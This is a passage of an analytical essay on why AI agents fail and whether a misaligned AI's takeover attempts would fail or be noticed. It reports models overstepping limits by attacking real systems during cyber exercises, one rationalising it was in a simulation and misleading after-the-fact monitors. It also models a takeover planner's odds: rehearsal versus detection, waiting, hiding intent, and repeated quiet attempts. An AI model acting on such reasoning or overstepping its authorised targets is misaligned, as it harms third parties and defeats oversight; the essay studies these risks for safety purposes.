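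That result is not unique to GPT-5. Zhao cites a count in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if runs were independent. Zhao also cites an estimate that the 50 percent horizon becomes about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if an agent must succeed four times out of four. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and perfectly repeatable results would not shorten it at all. So both luck and fixed differences between tasks affect whether an agent succeeds.

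An agent that fails every time may have the knowledge it needs but make the same execution error on every run. Zhao found an example using a chain of simple sums, in which each step multiplies the last answer by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, which reasoned before answering, got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same chain continued to step 48, it got the first 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs. Those steps were unchanged, but the model had to find its numbers in longer lists, which accounted for most of the drop. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse on the shared steps of a longer chain.

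An agent may therefore fail at a step in a long task that it could do in a short one. When Zhao gave the first model the correct answer to step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Dividing work into checked stages has this benefit, but only if someone can verify the intermediate answers.

Other failures look much less like slips, and steadier execution would do little to prevent them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for its November update, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Better reasoning from the same materials might close these gaps, or METR's staff may know things about good tests that people learn only from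 experience with bad ones.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether errors become more random or more systematic as models improve and tasks get longer. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

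For coding tasks, the incoherent share of an agent's error is the chance that a test it failed once would pass on another run. If the agent passes a test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherent share, which is variance divided by error, is *p*. An agent can therefore become more incoherent just by improving. If its pass rate rises from 10 to 90 percent, it makes far fewer errors, but the share of its error that is random also rises from 10 to 90 percent.

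In every setting the researchers tested, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but clearly more incoherent, which makes the finding on length fairly strong.

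The results on capability were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models learned the right direction sooner than they learned to follow it consistently, so bias fell much faster than variance as size increased.

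They conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the best models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, date from 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers, so a wrong goal had little chance to appear. They themselves expect systematic error to dominate if developers train a very capable model on a badly specified goal.

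A knowledge gap can cause random errors. A student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and guesses will give different answers on different days. Friction can also cause errors that aren't random, as with Zhao's long lists, where execution errors recurred on the same steps. An investigator can find out whether a failure was bad luck by rerunning the task, but can find out whether knowledge would have prevented it only by supplying the missing fact, as Sinha and colleagues did.

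Repetition can also reduce errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several attempts at science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. But in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, taking a majority vote among attempts improved results only marginally. An agent acting in the world often can't combine several attempts, because the first one has already changed the situation.

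### Several agents, and nobody in charge of safety

A team of agents can provide some slack, since one agent can catch another's mistakes. But Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models grow, which makes common-cause failure more likely.

The agents also have to bother to check. Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), investigated why a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent even when developers have trained every member to behave well. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member does less because others are present. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

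Social psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility in human bystanders since the 1960s, and Scott Sagan gave it as one reason to doubt that extra guards make a nuclear site safer. It causes two kinds of failure in a team of AI agents. When an agent skips a check because it assumes another agent will do it, the team is left with a knowledge gap that the check would have closed. An agent that sees a problem but treats it as another agent's job has the knowledge and fails to act, which is the sort of friction Clausewitz complained about in the Prussian command.

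Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team. With either change, someone knows what to check, even though the agents are no more capable than before.

### Tests that reached real systems

The most serious recent failures involved single agents. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In these exercises, all built by the same outside partner, each model was instructed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because the environment was misconfigured. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its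 released products.

People made the first error when they configured the exercise incorrectly. This was an execution error, because everyone involved knew that the exercise should be isolated. The faulty configuration stayed in place because of a knowledge gap, which a simple check of the connection would have closed. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. Another fault was that the instructions never specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

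The models' part is harder to classify and differed from case to case. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. It almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests the failure was largely a knowledge gap, though a more careful agent would have checked whether the attack was authorised before acting.

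An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Most of its evidence pointed the other way, so it could have closed this knowledge gap by reasoning. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped its attack at once. But when Anthropic reran the incident from various points, the model usually carried on attacking, so its stopping was partly due to chance.

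Claude Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it obtained to get into a real company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures. It later tested the explanation by changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

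Ignorance explains little of what Mythos 5 did, because it already had strong evidence that the internet was real, and more evidence hardly changed its plan. Friction doesn't explain it either, since the model carried out a long series of steps very competently. Anthropic calls the two problems *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what it had done. The plan was a failure only by the standards of the people who had set the task.

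Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but did so less often when it had a task to finish. Asking an agent how sure it is may thus produce a worse answer in the middle of a task than before it starts.

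The same bias misled monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They caught the other main incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they too wrongly concluded from its reasoning that everything was simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

Later models behave better in simulations of these incidents. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI built a similar test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating,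 correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the lower rates to predict how a model would behave if it reached the real internet by accident.

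## Which kind of failure a misaligned AI would face

Anthropic found no sign that the models in those incidents had any goal beyond the exercise. Nobody has recorded a serious attempt by an AI to take power, so there are no failures of that kind to sort by cause. People predict how one would go by comparing it with human plots, rocket launches and chess programs, and those who agree that AI will become very capable draw opposite conclusions from these comparisons.

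### The case that friction would defeat early plans

Adam Elkus complains in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that in stories about AI catastrophe, only the humans meet friction. In these stories, a machine without a body gains power through a network of human helpers, none of whom misunderstands an order, steals the money or changes their mind.

Elkus offers Vladimir Putin as a more realistic mastermind. Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine almost alone, but he needed agents on the ground to tell him who would collaborate and who would fight. Nobody around him could contradict him, so each layer of informants, spies and senior officers told the layer above what it wanted to hear. An AI would depend on people at least as much, and people are good at fooling machines. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to push up the prices set by the companies' software, and much of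 the traffic that websites measure is fake.

The Putin example is weaker than it looks. His main problem was a knowledge gap, and a planner who understood that frightened subordinates flatter their leader could have looked for other sources. He had also risen to the top of Russian politics by getting people to do what he wanted. So the invasion shows that a plan relying on other people can fail badly, but not how often such plans fail. Elkus concedes that these objections don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

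Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that the further ahead a prediction looks, the less a sophisticated method gains over a rough guess, and that beyond some point it gains nothing. They therefore expect intelligence to help much more in engineering than in long-term strategy, and think an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

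Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much as they did. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

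The same data also support the opposite view, because executives' scores rise with company size, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest. Every score in the table is within the human range, so we can't learn much from the comparison about a planner far outside it. A reader commented on the essay that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them.

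Two of Barak and Edelman's other points hold up better. The first is that an AI can't practice in the real world the way a chess program does, by returning to an earlier position and trying a different move. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the end and learning from the result shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, just as a 100-step plan's chance of success does. The second is that an AI with long-term goals would face people who also have AI. Barak and Edelman imagine those people using systems with only short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. Agents now finish tasks that take a person a week, which is still short-term by this standard but much longer than what systems could handle in 2022.

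Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capability may grow indefinitely but think people can keep it from turning into power. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading anyone to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error. If this prediction is right, an AI planner would still face much of the trouble Elkus describes.

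One argument is that learning in the real world is slow when mistakes do serious damage. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because nobody could let them crash as often as AlphaZero lost. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so an AI can't learn it by reading.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail in small jobs before anyone trusts them with big ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This seems right about a system that blunders, but it does not cover one that behaves well until it has more power. To catch that kind of system, they rely on engineers to detect deception, and they point out that engineers can examine the internals of a system they are testing. But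 good behavior in a test is hard to interpret if a model can tell a simulation from the real thing, as some newer Claude models could.

### How a capable planner would respond

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take the opposite view. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book argues that "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it". MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that obstacles would not save us from a *superintelligence*, an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. The chess program Stockfish immediately makes new plans when an opponent blocks its old ones. An AI would need the same flexibility to carry out long projects in a world full of surprises.

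An agent that keeps correcting its course can reach a distant goal without predicting far ahead, like a pinball player who nudges the ball after every bounce. This answers part of Barak and Edelman's case. But the agent then depends again on the people and instruments that inform it and carry out its corrections.

MIRI concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Suppose a project needs five years of thought and five years of tests. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than people would finish the thinking in under five hours, but the tests would still take five years. It could finish much sooner only by testing less, which MIRI expects it to do. MIRI compares programmers who try out several designs a day with the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations so that they need few real tests. Every test would seem slow to a mind that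 fast, so MIRI says it "can afford to treat everything like a space probe".

The comparison with space probes is slightly flawed, because even careful people lose them. A better thinker might well have caught the flaw that crashed Mars Polar Lander by reading the documents. But it could not have deduced how long the third Falcon 1's new engine would keep producing thrust in a vacuum after shutdown. It could only have suspected a problem and allowed a few more seconds before stage separation.

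A good planner who understands how risk accumulates over a long plan will allow more time and prefer a plan with few steps, spare resources and chances to recover. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could try several approaches at once and would need only one to work. Five independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, give a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But attempts designed by the same planner are unlikely to be independent, because a single wrong belief about how people will react could make them all fail. Each attempt is also another thing for people to notice.

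A planner can also wait for better odds. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can act decisively. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, thinks the wait could last years or decades while the AI accumulates resources and influence. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* attributes a similar idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that avoids trying anything humans could detect and stop.

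Waiting is risky too. If an AI estimates its chance of success at 10 percent today and 50 percent in a year, it does better to wait unless there is more than an 80 percent chance that its developers will replace, retrain or catch it in the meantime. Developers often replace a model within a year. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that a model which expects its values to change before it is capable of a takeover might make a clumsy or partial attempt. A model that didn't mind whether it or a successor took power would not have this reason to hurry.

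A misaligned AI's opponents would face friction too, and both camps cite the Covid-19 pandemic. Elkus asks how an AI could steer humanity when the public health community, with all its information and brainpower, could not get Americans to wear masks. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, from their book's online supplement, note that millions of deaths did not lead the world to ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, although a laboratory leak was at least a possible cause of the pandemic.

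People who are hard to steer are also hard to organize. This hinders a misaligned AI that needs many people to do something specific, but helps one that only needs them to fail to agree on a response in time. Watts's view that the difference in friction between two sides matters more than the total seems to apply here too.

### The sources of friction, one by one

*Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) applies Clausewitz's list of danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance to a superintelligent AI in command of military operations. Compagnoni thinks such an AI would adjust to events at once, never let up, and "suffer no friction compared to humans". But the article also accepts that nonlinear dynamics make perfect knowledge impossible. This should have tempered the conclusion, because never tiring doesn't help an AI predict a storm that grew from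 a disturbance too small to measure.

The table separates the sources of friction that depend on having a human body from those that do not.

| Source | For an AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Mostly vanishes | It has no body in danger and no shaking hands |
| Fatigue | Vanishes | Machines don't tire, though long tasks can cause other errors |
| Weather and faulty hardware | Remain | Storms and broken parts affect any plan in the physical world |
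| Opponents | Remain | They can adapt, randomise and use AI themselves |
| Coordination on its own side | Changes | Copies may share aims and skills, but also blind spots |
| Dependence on people | Changes | It may need people for physical work, but less so as automation spreads |
| Novelty | May grow | Nobody has done this before |
| Secrecy | May grow | It has to hide from the people who built it and run it |

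A misaligned AI would have the advantage of not feeling fear or fatigue, which Clausewitz's remedy of long habituation largely served to blunt. Some models do have a counterpart to fatigue called self-conditioning, in which their earlier errors make later ones more likely. Reasoning before they answer can remove this effect, so it may not last.

Armies need discipline because soldiers think for themselves. An AI running as many copies of one model would avoid some of this trouble, because the copies would have the same training, could exchange messages quickly, and might want the same things. They could still disagree about the facts, as fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 often did with the copy that was midway through its task. Where the copies do agree, they may all make the same mistake, which is a common-cause failure. A hundred human conspirators will probably include someone who spots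 the flaw in a plan, but a hundred copies of one model may all miss it.

A human conspirator may also go to the police. Copies of an AI are less likely to do so, at least if they share the same loyalties. An AI that recruits human helpers risks being exposed by them and is slowed by their working hours. It is uncertain how long an AI would need such helpers. Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and the debate below it consider a future in which many AI models are deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure. Barak agrees that if all of them suddenly acted maliciously, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage, possibly up to extinction. Ordinary economic change may therefore remove the friction that comes from depending on people, without any effort by the AI.

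Novelty seems the best reason to expect an early takeover attempt to fail. New rockets often failed on their first flights, even though the engineers had decades of other people's flights to study. An AI trying to take power would have no earlier attempts of the same kind to learn from. It could learn something from human coups and frauds, but it would be a new kind of agent facing opponents with new tools. Rocket companies could also try again after a failure, which the AI might not be able to do.

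### What secrecy costs

Trials, rehearsals and spare resources reduce the risk of failure but are harder to arrange in secret, as the planners of Operation Eagle Claw found. A misaligned AI would have the same problem, since a trial or stockpile that helps it prepare might also expose it.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that it's impossible to get good at most things without practice, and that neither simulation nor faster learning can make up for a lack of practice, because the relevant data mostly don't exist. The essay is about AI companies, which can ask for data openly. If the essay is right, an AI with something to hide would be even worse off.

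Some illustrative figures show how much this might matter. Suppose a plan has a 20 percent chance of working without preparation, and each rehearsal removes a tenth of the remaining risk of failure. The table gives the chance that the AI completes its rehearsals unnoticed and then succeeds.

| Rehearsals | No risk of notice | 1% risk per rehearsal | 5% risk per rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
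| 5 | 53% | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 72% | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 90% | 74% | 32% |
| 40 | 99% | 66% | 13% |

If nobody is watching, more rehearsal always improves the AI's chance of success. If each rehearsal carries a 5 percent risk of detection, the AI does best to stop after eight or nine, which gives it about a 43 percent chance. At a 1 percent risk, its best chance rises to about 74 percent. Monitoring can therefore protect people even if it never catches an attempt in progress, because it makes rehearsal riskier for the AI.

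This point deserves only limited weight, however, because much of the practice an AI would want is ordinary work. A model that runs projects, manages other agents and negotiates with suppliers gets better at those things with its owners' approval. Barak expects models to move from an intern's work to a junior employee's and then to managing teams. An AI would need secret practice only for the skills and facts specific to taking power. The most important of these is probably how people would respond to an AI that openly defied them. A simulation of that response might miss whatever the planner had not thought to include, as SpaceX's slosh simulations missed the bump.

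Secret projects can also have a lot of slack. Iraq, for example, secretly pursued three methods of enriching uranium at once. But Iraq had its own territory, police and budget, and it still had no bomb. An AI running on computers that somebody else owns and monitors would start from a much weaker position. That difference would largely disappear if the AI gained control of its own computers without oversight.

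So the claim holds best for early attempts by closely watched systems. It gets weaker as AI does more of the world's legitimate work.

### Failing and being noticed

Whether a first attempt fails matters less if the AI can quietly try again. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that it fails in a way people notice. Suppose a noticed failure ends all further attempts, while an unnoticed one leaves the AI exactly where it began. Its chance *P* of eventual success is then

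*P* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *d*)*P*,

because it either succeeds at once or, after an unnoticed failure, has the same chance again. Rearranging gives

*P* = *s*/(*s* + *d*).

| Success per attempt (*s*) | Noticed failure per attempt (*d*) | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 0.004 | 83% |

An AI that succeeds once in five attempts has a one-in-three chance overall if people notice half of its failures. If they notice only one failure in 20, its chance rises to about five in six, even though it is no better at carrying out its plans. Doubling its success rate instead would have raised its chance only from a third to a half. The AI in the bottom row is a tenth as likely to succeed on each attempt and a tenth as likely to give itself away. Its overall chance is also about five in six, but it takes about 42 attempts on average instead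 of four.

Several of the assumptions favor one side or the other. The formula treats *s* and *d* as fixed, but an AI might learn from quiet failures and people might improve their monitoring. It also allows any number of attempts. If the AI in the third row had time for only three, its chance of success would fall from 83 to 47 percent. Finally, the formula leaves out what each quiet failure might use up, such as money, access or a helper's patience.

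The least realistic assumption may be that a noticed failure stops everything. If people respond effectively to only a fraction *r* of the failures they notice, *d* becomes *rd*. With *s* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.4, responding to half of them raises the AI's chance from 33 to 50 percent, and responding to one in ten raises it to 83 percent. Responding to a tenth of the noticed failures has the same effect as noticing a tenth as many and responding to them all.

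Yudkowsky and Soares think people respond to very little. They recall that fifteen years ago, some expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "more or less, a collective shrug". That judgement dates from August 2025, and the tests were contrived, which gave people a reason to discount them. But effective action also has to cover more than the system that failed, because if one company withdraws its model, another company's model could still make the next attempt.

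### Which failures people would recognise as warnings

Execution errors and breakdowns are probably the easiest failures to notice. A slip mid-plan leaves something half done, such as an unexplained transfer or a crashed program, and someone cleans it up. These failures are also easy to misread, because ordinary software fails in the same ways every day. An engineer who finds the fault may fix it without asking what the program was for.

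Knowledge gaps can make a misaligned AI's failure either obvious or hard to detect. If the AI doesn't know that somebody is monitoring it, it may openly carry out a series of competent steps, which is much harder to explain as an accident. If it merely misjudges whether someone will cooperate, it may get no answer and leave no evidence. Failures caused by irreducible chance could be the hardest to notice, since something like a power cut might end a plan without anyone ever learning that it existed.

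The clearest warnings would come from an AI that executes well but misunderstands how closely people are watching. This argument is based on the nature of the failures and has no data behind it. Even when an AI carries out its steps competently, people may misinterpret them. Anthropic, for example, at first took the break-ins by its own models for something closer to operational failures.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that an event works as a warning if it is plausible, arrives early enough for people to react, makes a strong impression and happens suddenly. Small execution errors usually don't make a strong impression. A long run of them may not seem sudden either, since each is only slightly worse than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same danger, predicting that neither a slightly harder escape attempt by AIs nor a more competent one some time later will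 be treated as news.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers can learn much from a failure even when they take it seriously. After fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a worn silver-plated wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. It changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Nobody can trace an AI's bad behaviour to anything like that wire, because the model's internal workings come from training rather than from its developers' design. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

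That was a fair description of much practice in 2025, but it leaves out that Anthropic could rerun its incidents and change what the model saw. NASA could not put the Apollo 1 crew through the same test again with a different wire. Anthropic's reruns show which evidence changes a model's behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it, and "recklessness" is still a much vaguer diagnosis than a bare wire beside a leak.

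The earliest attempts would probably not be typical. If many AI systems privately estimated their chances and only those that thought the odds were good acted, the first to act would tend to be those that had overestimated most. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that models are very strong at some things and weak at others, so a model can easily overestimate itself or misunderstand an important constraint. Such a failure would come from a gap in the AI's knowledge of its own abilities. People who saw it might wrongly conclude that AI systems in general are too incompetent to worry about, when the more cautious ones had not yet tried.

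### Slightly above human level, and far above it

An AI slightly more capable than the best people would face nearly every difficulty described so far. It would still make slips, though perhaps not many. It would know more than any one person but have no experience of the task it was attempting. Its opponents would have help from AI systems almost as capable, if those systems were trustworthy. It would probably need people for physical work, and its developers could replace it. Its first plans could easily fail from friction or gaps in knowledge, and the evidence from rockets suggests they often would.

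Barak argues that because capabilities have grown continuously so far, harmful failures should grow in size and become visible well before any AI could kill everyone. If disaster happened anyway, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all", not because they had only one.

An AI far above human level would have filled most of the knowledge gaps that reasoning can close, and would make fewer slips. It could not predict events beyond the prediction horizon or the result of a fair coin toss, but it could choose plans that did not depend on either. It would also be better at knowing when not to act. In the formula, an AI with a 20 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of noticeable failure on each attempt succeeds before it fails noticeably 95 percent of the time. This is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning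 shots". They expect any clear disaster that could serve as a warning to come from a much weaker AI, and worry that people would then draw lessons only about weak AI.

One commenter on Barak's essay describes the disagreement using two levels of ability. At level X, AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims can reliably avoid detection. At level Y, they can take over. If Y is far above X, people can study only systems below X, and the methods they develop must keep working up to Y without another visible failure. The systems they study may also be misleading, because those systems cannot reliably hide their aims. If AI systems can take over before they can reliably hide, there should be visible attempts, but some might succeed.

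Barak finds it unlikely that models would hide their intentions perfectly while still imperfect at everything else. MIRI replies, in effect, that this skill is unusually easy, because lying low until an opportunity arises is "a sufficiently obvious strategy" that even relatively unintelligent people can manage it. Doing nothing suspicious does take fewer difficult steps than seizing power, which supports MIRI's view, but a widely used model has to avoid suspicion in every conversation, which supports Barak's. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of giving itself away in each conversation, and the slips were independent, it would have about a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in a million conversations.

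Somebody would still have to find that one conversation and understand it. A model slightly above human level might slip up often enough for investigators to see a pattern, but one far above it might slip up so rarely that they would have only a single odd transcript, which they could explain innocently.
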